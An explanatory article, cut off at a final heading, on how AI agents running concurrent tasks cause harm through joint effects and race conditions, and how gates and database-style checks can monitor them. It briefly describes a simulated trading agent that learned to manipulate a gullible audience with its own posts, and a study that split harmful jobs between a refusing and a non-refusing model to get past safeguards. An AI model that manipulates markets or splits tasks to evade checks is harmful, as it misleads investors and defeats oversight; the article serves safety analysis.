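# Autonomous agents that act in parallel: how concurrent tasks cause unexpected harm, and how they can be monitored and stopped

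## What it means for an agent to do several things at once

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, with little or no human input between steps. It acts through tools that let it, for example, search the web, run commands on a computer, send emails or place orders on a stock exchange. The simplest agents wait for each action to finish before starting the next. Many agents in 2026 can start several actions at once, often in settings where files, messages and prices change while they work.

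Developers want agents to do several things at once because it saves time. But checking each action by itself can miss harm that the actions cause only in combination. For example, an agent can publish an accurate article and place a reasonable trade that are harmful only together. Overlapping tasks can also overwrite each other's work or pass an error back and forth, and the person in charge may not find out until the last action has taken effect.

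### How an agent works

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers put it inside a program that lists the available tools, runs any tool call the model writes, and adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model takes in next. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) sums up the cycle as reading, thinking, replying or calling tools, and then starting over.

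Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, put the same loop into symbols. In a slightly simplified form, let $q$ be the task, $a_t$ the action the agent takes at step $t$ (a tool plus the inputs for it) and $r_t$ whatever it sees as a result. Just before step $t$, the agent's history is

$$H_t = (q, a_1, r_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$$

The model picks $a_t$ on the basis of this history and any notes it keeps. The tool runs in an environment whose state is $s_t$, returns the result $r_t$, and leaves the environment in a new state, $s_{t+1}$. The program then adds the new entries to the end of the history:

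$$H_{t+1} = H_t \oplus (a_t, r_t)$$

The sign $\oplus$ means "append", so the loop adds new entries to the context but never corrects earlier ones. If the agent read a price of $100 at step 3, its context at step 40 still contains that $100, even if the price on the exchange has changed since. Programs for long tasks often replace old entries with summaries, but summarizing an old price doesn't update it. The agent has to read the price again to get the current one.

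This description of the loop also assumes, for simplicity, that the environment moves from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ only when the agent calls a tool. This holds for a crossword, but a stock market also changes between the agent's tool calls.

*Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper that applies ideas from database research to groups of agents, defines a read as an action that leaves the shared environment unchanged and a write as an action that changes it. Opening a file is a read. Saving a file is a write, and so is sending a message, because it changes somebody else's mailbox. The agent's own context is not part of the shared environment, since no other agent can edit it directly, so reasoning alone doesn't change that environment.

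### Three ways for actions to overlap

Actions are concurrent when their time spans overlap, so one can begin or take effect before another has finished. An agent can act concurrently through parallel tool calls, background tasks or sub-agents.

With parallel tool calls, the model writes several calls at once and the program runs them in parallel. *W&D* (2026), a study of research agents, notes that the interfaces of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic support this, and that the benefit is fewer rounds of the loop, which reduces waiting time and cost. But the model writes every call in the batch from the same context, so no call can use the result of another. If one call buys shares and another publishes an article about the purchase, the model has written the article before anyone knows whether the purchase went through.

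A background task is a slow action that the agent starts and leaves running while it does something else. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, runs background commands this way without starting a second agent. The model then has to track which results it has and which it is still waiting for, and models are not very good at this. *AsyncTool* (2026), a benchmark that gives one agent several tasks and delays the tool results, found that models performed clearly worse than with immediate results, especially when they continued a task before getting the result they needed. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, in which the program holds back sensitive calls until the model confirms them.

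A main agent can also divide a task among other agents, called sub-agents. Anthropic describes a sub-agent in Claude Code as having its own context, instructions, tool access and permissions, and as returning only a summary; by default it runs in the background. The main benefit of the separate context is that search results and logs don't fill up the main agent's context. But a sub-agent's context doesn't include what the others have read, and the main agent has only a short account of what each one did. All these agents still change the same environment, so the work of Yang and colleagues on groups of agents also applies to a single main agent with sub-agents.

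A long sequence of actions differs from parallel action because the agent can use the result of each action before it chooses the next. An agent that takes 500 actions one after another can drop the article after the purchase fails. It may still make many mistakes, but they don't come from overlap. Independent agents with different owners do overlap in time, sometimes by the thousand, but no single program starts all of them, keeps their records or can stop them. With one agent and its sub-agents, a single owner could at least in principle do all of that.

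### A world that moves while the model reasons

An environment is dynamic if it can change between when an agent checks it and when the agent acts. The change may come from other people, other programs, or another of the agent's own tasks. Shared folders and inboxes are dynamic, but an archive that nobody edits is not.

Such environments are especially hard for agents because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a model reasons for seconds or minutes, while a tool typically completes its work in milliseconds. The world can change many times while the model reasons, and the agent may then act on a stale read, an old value that is no longer correct.

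Some invented numbers give a feel for the size of the problem. Suppose a colleague edits a shared file at random moments, on average once every ten minutes. If changes arrive at an average rate $\lambda$ and the gap between reading and writing is $\Delta$, the chance of at least one change during the gap is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda\Delta}$$

If an ordinary program reads the file and writes to it 30 milliseconds later, the chance that the file has changed in between is about 1 in 20,000. If an agent reasons for 30 seconds before writing, the chance is about 5%, and after three minutes it is 26%. Faster tools would barely help the agent, because reasoning takes up nearly all of the time between the read and the write. On a busy exchange where a price changes ten times a second, an agent that reasons for 30 seconds will be 300 changes behind.

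Not every overlap is dangerous. Yang and colleagues limit their argument to agents that share something that can change, and they expect less trouble where agents work from separate inputs. A model can also receive new input while it reasons, though this helps only if the input includes what changed. Yakushev and colleagues built a framework for this and got it working with existing Qwen models, without extra training, on live video, video games and system monitoring. They also had models write and modify their own parallel routines, which worked but not yet reliably.

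### The running example: an agent that reports on a market and trades in it

A firm might use one agent both to write and publish market news and to trade on the same market with the firm's money. The agent gives each job to a sub-agent, and both sub-agents run all day.

| | News task | Trading task |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Company announcements, other outlets' reports, prices | Prices, published news, the firm's holdings |
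| Writes | Publishes, updates and retracts articles | Places and cancels orders |
| What its writes can change for the other task | The news that the trading task reads and, if readers act on it, the prices | The prices and trading volumes that the news task reports |

The two sub-agents can affect each other without exchanging messages because the market connects them, as the bottom row shows. A story about a company can move its share price, which the trading task reads. A large order can also move the price, and the news task may then report the move. The strength of this connection depends on the number of readers and the size of the orders. A newsletter with forty subscribers and a trading account with $500 would not move the share price.

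This is a thought experiment, but two published works come close to it. *Workflow is All You Need* (2025) proposes, as future work, a closed loop in a simulated market, where one agent writes financial news, a second trades on it, and the resulting prices become material for the next report.

Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, simulated a trading program that learned by trial and error, with the change in its portfolio's value as its only reward. At each step, the program chose how many shares to buy or sell and the mood of a social media post, from extremely negative to extremely positive. A small language model wrote the post, and a second simulated trader bought or sold according to the mood of the posts it received. Byrd compared 180 runs in which the program could post with 180 in which it could only trade. Averaged over nine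 securities, posting raised its daily profit from about $533 to about $803, although nobody had told it to influence anyone.

Three limitations weaken this result. For every security, the variation in profit between runs exceeded the average profit. The figures also come from the same market hours on which the program had trained, and the second trader had no way to learn that the posts were unreliable. Byrd's simulation therefore shows that a program can profit from its own posts when its audience is gullible, but real markets may respond far less. Byrd's program was also rewarded for manipulation, whereas the firm in the thought experiment wants accurate news and sensible trades, so any harm there would have to come from the overlap between publishing and trading.

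### Which of the ingredients exist in 2026

Parallel sub-agents are now common in coding products. The programmer Willison (2026) lists support for sub-agents in OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Visual Studio Code and Cursor. One command included with Claude Code splits a large change among 5 to 30 sub-agents. The decision to run agents in parallel has also started to move from the user to the model. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's *Subagents* page said that Codex would start sub-agents only when users explicitly asked. By September, OpenAI had added an "Ultra" setting, for eligible accounts, in which ChatGPT can delegate work on its own initiative. The spring page also recommended parallel agents mainly for tasks that read a lot, such as exploring code, and urged more care with tasks that write, because agents that edit at the same time can create conflicts.

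Publicly available tools let agents place trades through MetaTrader, a trading platform, and send cryptocurrency through Coinbase. These are among the 177,436 public agent tools that Stein (2026) examined in *How are AI agents used?*, which covers November 2024 to February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents. Stein sorted them into perception tools, which get data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Perception and action correspond roughly to reads and writes. Over the 16 months, action tools grew from 27% to 65% of downloads. The number of public servers (the small programs that package these tools) with some ability to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

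That last rise is about 34-fold. The number of public tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold over the same period, so payment tools seem to have grown at about the same rate as tools in general. The download figures count installations, and Stein can't observe whether an agent ever called an installed tool. He has download data for only 3,854 of 19,388 servers, and he counts one installation as one use of every tool on the server. He suggests that the numbers may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Private tools inside firms don't appear in the data, so the public collection is a lower bound on what agents can do.

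The Bloomberg story *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started*, published in the Los Angeles Times, describes a growing number of retail traders who use agents to trade shares and cryptocurrency and to bet on events in prediction markets. One of them, software engineer Jake Nesler, spent two and a half weeks teaching Claude his approach to risk, then gave it a simulated account with $100,000. It lost money in its first week. After he tuned it, it made about 7% in 30 days, compared with roughly 4.5% for the S&P 500 share index, but with falls of up to 22% along the way. He also gave it about $30 to use on the prediction market Kalshi, and it eventually lost all of it.

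One trader's results over a month are not evidence of skill, and Nesler doesn't recommend using the agent with real cash. It is more telling that Polymarket, OKX, Bybit and Kraken have all introduced interfaces that make it easier for agents to place trades. They have a commercial reason to do so, because bots trade often and exchanges earn from volume. The effect on markets is still unknown. None of the traders in the story has an agent that also publishes news, but that ability would not be unusual, since Stein's classification of action tools already includes social media.

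## Actions that are safe alone and harmful together

Developers often put a check in front of an agent's actions. Before a tool call goes out, a filter, a second model or a person looks at it and allows or refuses it. Anyone who trusts such checks to keep a whole run safe is relying on an argument:

1. Every action passed a check made on it alone.
2. A set of actions does no more harm than its members would do separately.
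3. Therefore the set is safe.

If $h(S)$ is the harm done by a set of actions $S$, premise 2 says, for two actions $a$ and $b$, that

$$h(\{a,b\}) \le h(\{a\}) + h(\{b\})$$

When each action does no harm alone, the right-hand side is zero and the conclusion follows. Real checks usually allow a little risk, and small risks add up. Ten payments with an expected loss of $90 each would all pass a limit of $100 per payment, but their total expected loss would be $900. A cap on the total expected loss solves that problem without anyone having to understand how the payments interact. The bigger problem is that premise 2 is false.

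Actions that are safe alone can cause harm together in three ways. They can have a joint effect that none of them has alone. They can collide, for example when one overwrites what another has just written. Or they can form a feedback loop, in which an error in one action's output comes back to the agent as input for the next. A joint effect can cause harm without any bad timing, even when each action runs only once and does exactly what it was meant to do.

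### Soup bowls and spring handles

Researchers in logic-based AI encountered joint effects decades ago, when they tried to describe actions precisely enough for a program to predict the outcome. In *The Event Calculus Explained*, Shanahan gives an example he credits to Gelfond and colleagues (1991). If someone lifts only the left or only the right side of a full bowl of soup, the soup spills, but if they lift both sides at once, the bowl rises and nothing spills.

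Shanahan needs five rules for this. Two of them say that each lift causes a spill. A third says that both lifts together take the bowl off the table, and the last two say that each lift cancels the other's effect on the soup. So the pair gains one effect and loses another. If $E(S)$ stands for everything that a set of actions changes from a given starting point, the joint effects of $a$ and $b$ are

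$$J(a,b) = E(\{a,b\}) \setminus \big(E(\{a\}) \cup E(\{b\})\big)$$

The sign $\setminus$ means "without". For the soup bowl, $J$ contains only the bowl leaving the table. The spill is a cancelled effect, since each lift causes it alone but the two lifts together don't.

The lifts are harmful alone and safe together, which is the reverse of the dangerous case. A check on single actions would forbid both lifts and so prevent anyone from serving the soup. *Time, Concurrency, and Processes* (Reiter, 2001) has an example that works the other way, a door with a spring handle that locks again as soon as someone lets go. Neither turning the handle nor pushing the door opens it, but pushing while holding the handle down does. If the door is there to keep a toddler out of the cellar, a check on single actions would allow both, and the toddler could still get in by doing them together.

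Reiter also gives the example of a hot and a cold tap that share a spout. Turning off the cold tap is harmless if the hot tap is off, but it burns your hand if the hot tap is on. Whether the action is safe depends on what other actions have already done.

These examples also show that two actions can have a joint effect without happening at the same time. Reiter splits a long activity into an instant when it starts, an instant when it ends, and a process that runs in between. Pushing the door and holding down the handle are both processes. The processes do have to overlap for a joint effect. A purchase of shares takes a moment, but the holding lasts until someone sells it. An agent that buys shares at nine in the morning and publishes at three in the afternoon can therefore produce a joint effect with two calls that never overlapped. Running the tasks in parallel makes this easier to miss,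 since each check may take place before the other action exists.

### Why nobody can simply list the bad combinations

*Reasoning About Effects of Concurrent Actions* (Baral and Gelfond, 1997) extended a language for describing actions so that it could handle several at once. *Representing Concurrent Actions and Solving Conflicts* (Bornscheuer and Thielscher, 1994) explains how this works, using an earlier version of the language. A rule can apply to a single action or to a set of actions. When several actions happen together, each rule for a smaller set still applies unless a rule for a larger set contradicts it. For instance, running into a closed door hurts, but running into it while pressing the electric door opener opens it. The rule for the two actions together overrides the rule about getting hurt.

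But someone has to write the rule for the pair. Twenty actions form 190 pairs and more than a million sets, and Bornscheuer and Thielscher call it impractical to describe every combination. The usual alternative is to derive the effects of a set from the descriptions of its members, which assumes that the only joint effects are those on a list. Shanahan's method likewise assumes by default that actions have no effects beyond those in the rules. This is a sensible way to keep a description short, but using it as a safety check means assuming something close to premise 2 for every combination that nobody thought of.

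A program can at least detect contradictions. If one person pulls the door shut while two others press the opener and run into the door, the rules imply that the door is both open and closed. In Baral and Gelfond's language, the whole outcome is then undefined. In Bornscheuer and Thielscher's version, only the state of the door is uncertain, and a program can still conclude that the noise of the opener has woken the dog sleeping beside the door. Their version would be more useful to an operator because it shows which fact is uncertain. But harmful combinations often contain no contradiction. For example, a firm can both own shares in a company and publish an article about it.

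### The adviser and the columnist

In the thought experiment, the news task publishes an accurate, favourable article about a company whose shares the trading task has bought because they looked cheap. Publishing alone would give the firm no stake in how readers react, and buying alone would mislead nobody. Together, they leave readers unknowingly relying on a publisher that profits if they buy the shares. Nobody planned this, and someone checking either action alone would have found nothing wrong.

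Human advisers and journalists have combined the same two activities, and the US Supreme Court has ruled on both. In *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), an investment adviser with about 5,000 subscribers bought shares on six occasions in 1960 shortly before recommending them for long-term investment. Each time, the price rose within days of the recommendation and the adviser sold at a profit. The Court held that the adviser had to tell its clients about this practice, and that not doing so operated as a fraud on them under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The regulator didn't have to prove that the adviser meant to hurt anyone or that any client had lost money. The Court worried that an adviser who trades on the effect of its own advice may, even without realizing it, start to favor shares that will jump briefly instead of shares that will do well for clients.

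*Carpenter v. United States* (1987) concerned R. Foster Winans, who wrote a stock market column for the *Wall Street Journal*. He told two stockbrokers what would appear in the column and when, and they traded before publication. The trades earned about $690,000 over four months and about 27 columns. The trial court didn't find that he had altered any column to help the scheme. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the convictions for mail and wire fraud, because the contents and timing of the column were the newspaper's confidential property and Winans had used them for himself. The justices split four to four on the securities fraud charges, which left those convictions standing but set no precedent.

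Neither ruling fits the thought experiment exactly. In *Carpenter* the victim was the newspaper, and a firm that owns both the article and the trading account can't steal its own secret. The appeals court in that case remarked that the *Journal* might lawfully trade ahead of its own articles. *Capital Gains* is closer, but it concerns investment advisers, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Court held that the 1940 Act's definition of an adviser excludes publishers of genuine newsletters that give impersonal advice. So the firm might mislead its readers without breaking the law.

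This area of law has produced two remedies. Disclosure allows both actions but reveals the hidden stake. An information barrier stops one department from learning what another knows. For example, Rule 5280 of FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, forbids firms to trade on advance knowledge of their own unpublished research and requires them to limit what research staff can pass to trading staff.

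Separate contexts alone don't give sub-agents such a barrier, because the main agent reads a summary from each and writes their instructions, so it can pass news of a coming article to the trading task. A real barrier would have to restrict the main agent too. Even with a perfect barrier, the trading task could buy the shares for unrelated reasons on the morning of the article, and readers still wouldn't know about the firm's stake. The barrier also keeps both tasks from noticing the problem, so someone outside it has to see both sides. In banks, this is one of the compliance department's jobs.

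When an agent publishes an article and posts the disclosure separately, the timing of the two actions matters. Fox and Long (2003), in *Concurrency*, criticize Shanahan's soup bowl example because it requires both lifts at exactly the same moment, which no physical system can guarantee. They argue that a plan that depends on such precision is invalid. In their version, each lift starts to tilt the bowl, and the soup stays in as long as the second lift follows within some tolerance. The agent depends on a similar tolerance. If the disclosure fails to post or arrives an hour late, readers have already acted on the article without it. Putting the disclosure inside the article avoids this because the agent then takes only one action.

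### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The best-known general theory of harmful combinations comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow argues that in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will eventually combine into an accident, however careful everybody is. By complex he means that parts can interact in ways that operators neither expect nor see at the time, and by tightly coupled that steps follow one another quickly, with little slack to stop or improvise. His main case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed, and valves in the backup water supply had been left shut after maintenance. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

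An agent that runs parallel tasks in a fast market has both complex interactions and tight coupling to some degree. Perrow's theory suggests loosening the coupling, for instance with a rule that a firm may not trade a company's shares for a day before or after it publishes about that company. The theory can't be used to estimate how likely an accident is, and its claim that one will happen "sooner or later" is hard to test.

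Researchers who study high-reliability organizations objected that some groups run complex and dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) drew on studies of air traffic control, an electricity company and US Navy aircraft carriers. These organizations train constantly, build in backups, and let whoever knows most make the decisions when things get busy. On the carriers, even junior deck crew could suspend flight operations. This safety record is encouraging, but it depends on experienced people who watch each other's work and have time to speak up. A firm that hands both jobs to an agent to save on staff will have fewer of these people.

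The safety engineer Nancy Leveson thinks both sides confuse reliability with safety. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), she and three colleagues point out that air traffic control deliberately keeps aircraft far apart, which makes it loosely coupled, so its good record doesn't refute Perrow. She also objects that Perrow looks for combinations of failures, when an accident may involve no failure at all. One of her standard examples is the Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. The legs and the software each behaved as specified, but the legs most likely produced a signal as they unfolded that the software interpreted as touchdown, so it shut off the engines while the craft was still above the surface.

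Leveson's account fits joint effects best, because making parts more reliable doesn't help when they already work. She proposes starting from the harm, writing down a constraint that the whole system must satisfy, and making sure that something enforces it. For the market agent, one constraint might be that the firm never publishes about a company while holding an undisclosed stake in it. No check on the news task or the trading task alone could enforce this, because it involves both tasks. Her method gives people a systematic way to look for dangerous interactions, but someone still has to foresee each harm, and the method can't guarantee that they find them all.

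### What is known about AI agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that AI agents' operations could combine in harmful ways even when each one seems safe, and attributes this to the agents' unpredictability. Unpredictability makes the problem worse, but harmful combinations can occur without it, as in the soup bowl example, which is completely predictable. The paper recommends agents that leave people some control, which helps only if those people can see the combination. Someone who approves tool calls one by one depends on premise 2 just as much as an automatic filter does.

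*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Gradient Institute, covers the setting closest to this one, in which a single organization controls several agents. Reid and colleagues warn that agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. Most of the six kinds of failure they describe start with an agent getting something wrong, such as making an error that spreads to other agents or misreading a message. The exception is mixed motives, where each agent sensibly pursues its own objective but the overall result is poor. The news and trading tasks could fail in this way. They recommend testing in stages, from simulations to limited real use, which is a reasonable way to find joint effects because these appear only when the agents run together.

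These are arguments, and experiments would be better evidence. To measure a joint effect, a researcher has to compare both actions together with each one alone. Byrd's simulated trading program comes close, since on average it earned more when it could trade and post on social media than when it could only trade. Byrd didn't run a version that could only post, but that version couldn't have earned anything from trading, so any extra profit must come from the combination. However, Byrd measured profit rather than harm, and the simulation's weaknesses, such as its gullible audience, apply here too.

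Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested combinations more directly in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). They split a harmful job into parts, then gave the difficult but innocent parts to a strong model that refuses harmful requests and the easy but harmful parts to a weak model that doesn't. Together the two models produced things like hacking scripts and insecure code much more often than either did alone. Premise 2 failed in practice here, and a filter applied only to the strong model's requests would have had little basis for refusing them. But the user in this experiment wants to do harm and splits up the job on purpose, so the results don't measure how often an agent with ordinary instructions would produce a harmful combination by accident.

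### Would a check with full context be enough?

A checker given the article, the order, the firm's holdings and the relevant rules would probably spot the conflict of interest, which is a good reason to build monitors that cover several tasks at once. But it would approve the same article on a day when the firm owned no shares, so its verdict is about the set, not the article alone. Premise 1 of the original argument therefore no longer holds, and neither does premise 2.

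If all requests pass through one gate, the gate can keep a set $A$ of the actions it has already approved and, for each new action $b$, check whether $h(A \cup \{b\})$ is acceptable. Twenty actions then need twenty checks, rather than a check of each of a million sets. The checks have to happen one after another, even if the actions later run in parallel. Otherwise two checkers could approve the article and the purchase at the same moment, with neither check including the other action.

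Order also matters because the gate always refuses whichever action comes second. If the trading task is approved first, the article has to wait or carry a disclosure, so a small purchase affects what readers see. An editor might prefer to cancel the purchase. The gate must also be able to approve some actions together, such as the two lifts of the soup bowl. Otherwise it will refuse the first lift before anyone has requested the second.

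Full context also doesn't guarantee the right verdict. In *Capital Gains*, a trial court and an appeals court both knew about the purchases and the recommendations, and both refused the order that the regulator wanted. The Supreme Court reversed them on the same facts. The dispute was over whether buying shares and then recommending them, without telling clients about the purchases, counted as fraud. An automated checker would need an answer to that question before it could enforce anything.

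## Parallel actions that overwrite or mislead each other

The conflict of interest between the article and the share purchase would exist even if the firm ran the two tasks one after the other. Other harms occur only when tasks overlap. Each task does its job properly, but one overwrites the other's work or acts on information that the other has just made wrong. This is a race condition, a fault that appears or not depending on the order in which overlapping actions take effect. Database engineers have worked on race conditions since the 1970s, and much of the research on parallel agents in 2026 tries to adapt their methods. The main difficulty is that agents work far more slowly than the database programs those methods were designed for.

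### Three ways to collide

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, constructs an example of a stale read, a value that has changed since the agent looked, in a travel-booking system:

- A flight agent reads the trip date, 14 June, and starts writing the booking. Meanwhile the user moves the trip to 21 June.
- The agent books a flight for 14 June.

A lost update occurs when two tasks start from the same version of something and the second to save erases the first one's change. Yang and colleagues describe two coding agents that share a file:

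- Both agents open the file. One speeds up a function and saves.
- The other fixes a bug in a different function and saves its own version, which doesn't contain the faster function.

The check-to-act gap is the time between confirming that an action is safe and carrying it out. Security researchers call it "time of check to time of use". Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, give the case of an agent that puts a set of data into service:

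- The agent sees that the data has passed validation and prepares to release it.
- A new validation fails, and the agent releases the data anyway.

This last fault is a stale read in which an action is judged safe because of an outdated value. Any check made before an agent acts can fail this way, because the facts can change between the approval and the action.

Researchers have found these faults in real software. Khan reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, using the project's own test. In a separate paper, *S-Bus* (2026), Khan had four agents write to the same entry in a shared store, and some of the work disappeared without an error message in all 20 trials. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a benchmark of 66 realistic tasks to study the check-to-act gap. Rewriting prompts, monitoring the outside state for changes, and fusing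 the check and the action into one tool together cut the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%. A review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), cites later work that found the same gap in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

### What counts as a correct parallel run

Suppose two numbers, $x$ and $y$, both start at 8. One task sets $x$ to half of $y$, and another sets $y$ to half of $x$. If the first task finishes before the second starts, $x$ ends at 4 and $y$ at 2. In the other order, $x$ ends at 2 and $y$ at 4. But if the tasks overlap and both read 8 before either writes, both numbers end at 4, which neither order can produce.

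A parallel run is serializable if its outcome equals that of running the same tasks one after another in some order. The overlapping run above is not serializable. Serializability is the usual standard of correctness because it lets developers think about one task at a time. If each task that starts from an acceptable state also ends in one, then so does any sequence of those tasks, and so does any serializable run. Without serializability, developers would have to consider every possible interleaving, and two tasks of ten actions each can interleave in 184,756 ways.

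A program can test whether a run is serializable by working out which tasks would have had to go before others. Task A must come before task B if B read or overwrote something A wrote, or changed something A had already read. If these requirements never form a loop, the run is serializable. In the example, each task read a number before the other changed it, so each would have had to go before the other, and the run is not serializable.

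As Mozafari (2026) points out in *BEGIN AI TRANSACTION*, the standard restricts the apparent order of reads and writes but not what the program computes in between. A task doesn't have to give the same result every time, so the standard can apply to language models, whose answers vary.

However, a serializable run can still have harmful joint effects, since these can occur even when tasks run one after the other. Researchers also disagree about whether serializability suits agents. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, think it doesn't fit long, nested work in which agents start other agents. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, adopt it, but only for agents with separate jobs, not for sub-agents that do parts of one job. The news and trading tasks in the thought experiment are called sub-agents, but their jobs are separate enough for the standard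 to make sense.

### The repair that missed a copy

Lyu and colleagues measured a collision on a live cluster run by Kubernetes, a system that manages software across a group of computers. Each service on the cluster runs from an image, a packaged copy of the program. A faulty update had put three services on the wrong image, and agent A had to find and repair all of them. Agent B had to prepare a "canary" for one of them, geo. A canary is a trial copy that later receives a small share of the live traffic. B was supposed to look up geo's current image and use it for the canary.

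1. A listed the services and found three on the wrong image. The canary didn't exist yet.
2. At 4.5 seconds, B read geo's image, which was still the bad one.
3. At 6.1 seconds, B created the canary from that image.
4. At 8.2 seconds, A repaired the three services on its list.

Both agents reported success, but the canary ended up on the bad image. No alarm went off, because the canary would receive no traffic until the next release.

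If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had finished first, A would have found the canary and repaired it as a fourth service. In either order, the canary would have ended up on the good image, so the actual run wasn't serializable. B read geo's image before A changed it, which puts B first, but A listed the services before B added the canary, which puts A first.

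A stronger model could make this fault rarer but not remove it. Lyu and colleagues conclude that no stronger model would have acted differently, since each step was correct when the agent took it, but this is slightly too strong. Agent A's final check listed the new canary, and A decided that it was not part of the incident. A more suspicious agent might have looked at the canary's image. That would have helped only because the canary happened to appear before the final check.

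### Separate things to write

A common precaution is to let agents write only to separate objects. For example, Anthropic instructs agents on a team in Claude Code to work on different sets of files. If the agents obey, they can't overwrite each other's work.

The canary case passes this test because A changed only existing services and B only created a new one. It still failed because of what the agents had read, since the rule restricts only writes.

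Mraz and colleagues describe a programming example in which one agent finds no references to a setting and deletes its definition, while another agent sees the definition and adds a reference to it. The agents edit different files, so their changes don't overlap, but the program now refers to a setting that no longer exists. Database researchers call this write skew. *Eureka* (2026), a system for running scientific agents in parallel, handles it by rejecting a task's changes if another task has since altered anything the first task read or wrote. Checking only the writes would not guarantee a serializable result, meaning one that the tasks could have produced by running one at a time.

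Agents' plans also change as they work, so nobody can be sure in advance what they will write. Mraz and colleagues describe a plan that gave three agents separate parts of Django, a framework for building websites. Two of the agents turned out to need the same test file. When the system combined their versions, one agent's test set-up hid the other's, and the tests still passed because they ran against the wrong set-up.

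### Locking and validation

Databases prevent collisions mainly by locking or by validation. With locking, a task takes a read lock on an item before reading it and a write lock before writing to it. Several tasks can share a read lock, but a write lock excludes all other tasks. A task holds its locks until it finishes so that other tasks can't read or overwrite half-finished work, as *Optimistic Deadlock Handling with Redo Log-Based Speculative Versioning under High Contention* (2026) explains. If two tasks each wait for a lock that the other holds, they are deadlocked, and the system has to cancel one, reverse its writes and restart it.

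When Lyu and colleagues ran the canary case with locks, both agents began by reading much of the cluster and took read locks on everything they read. B then couldn't add a service to the list A had locked, and A couldn't repair geo because B had locked it. After about 16 seconds they were deadlocked. The system cancelled B, which had to wait for A to finish and then start over. The result was correct but took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds for running one agent after the other.

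With validation, tasks run without waiting and keep their writes in a private draft. Just before a task publishes its draft, the system checks whether anything the task read has changed. If so, it discards the draft and the task starts again. In the canary case, A finished first, and its repairs invalidated B's work because B had looked at the whole cluster at the start. B discarded about 32 seconds of work. The result was again correct, but it took 63.7 seconds, longer than running the tasks one after another.

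Both methods assume that tasks are short. Nobody minds waiting a few milliseconds for a lock or repeating a few milliseconds of work, but an agent may hold a lock through minutes of reasoning, and a retry means paying for the reasoning again. Agents also read very widely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each file in a project changes at random about once every ten hours, and that an agent works for three minutes. If it has read one file, the chance that the file has changed is 0.5%. If it has searched 200 files, the chance that at least one has changed is

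$$1 - e^{-200 \times 3/600} \approx 63\%$$

With validation, the agent would then need an average of 2.7 attempts to finish a three-minute job.

Most of those changes wouldn't matter, so validating something narrower helps. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 16 operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting somebody access, in PostgreSQL, a widely used database. They made another program change the data at the worst moment, between the check and the write. An ordinary check followed by a separate write led to an unsafe result in 45.5% of decisions, the same rate as with no check.

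Zheng and colleagues then put the check inside the write itself, so that nothing could happen between the two, and compared three versions. The first rejected the write if anything in the system had changed, and it blocked every harmless change. The second checked only whether the item had a new version number, and it still blocked 80% of harmless changes. The third tested the actual safety conditions, such as "this data has passed validation", and blocked none. All three stopped every unsafe write that the stated conditions covered. But when the researchers added five hazards that those conditions didn't mention, the third version missed all five, because it tests only the conditions someone has written down.

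The program also shouldn't rely on the model to track which version it read. When Zheng and colleagues had three small models supply the version number, 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe write. One of the models, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had read in 43.7% of its proposals. The models' reported confidence didn't help either, since it was almost unrelated to whether the action was safe.

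### Nobody knows exactly what an agent has read

Validation needs a list of what each task read. A database can get this from the task's queries, but an agent can rely on anything in its context. Khan's S-Bus system tries to rebuild the list from the agents' web requests. On its main workload, only 26.1% of what the agents used in a given step appeared as a request in that step. Keeping the list for a whole session raises the coverage, but Khan estimates that it is still less than 70% of what the agents depended on. A validation check can therefore pass even when something the agent relied on has changed, because the system has no record of the agent reading it.

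The instructions, policies and tool descriptions that an agent relies on can also change. In Mozafari's example, a compliance agent collects evidence about a supplier under one policy, then pauses for a person's approval. During the pause, the company publishes a stricter policy and changes the meaning of a risk score. When the agent resumes, one branch uses the old findings and another follows the new rules. Every tool call succeeds, but the final report mixes two policies.

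Mozafari proposes recording which version of each policy, tool and search index a task uses, passing that record to its sub-agents, and refusing to combine branches with incompatible versions. He looked for the problem in popular public projects built with LangGraph, a framework for agents. Of 54 projects whose tasks could pause and resume, 4 had the conditions for it, though this doesn't show that anything went wrong in them. His strictest setting keeps the whole task on the versions it started with. That makes the report consistent, but a compliance department may not want a report based on an outdated policy.

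### Separate copies, merged later

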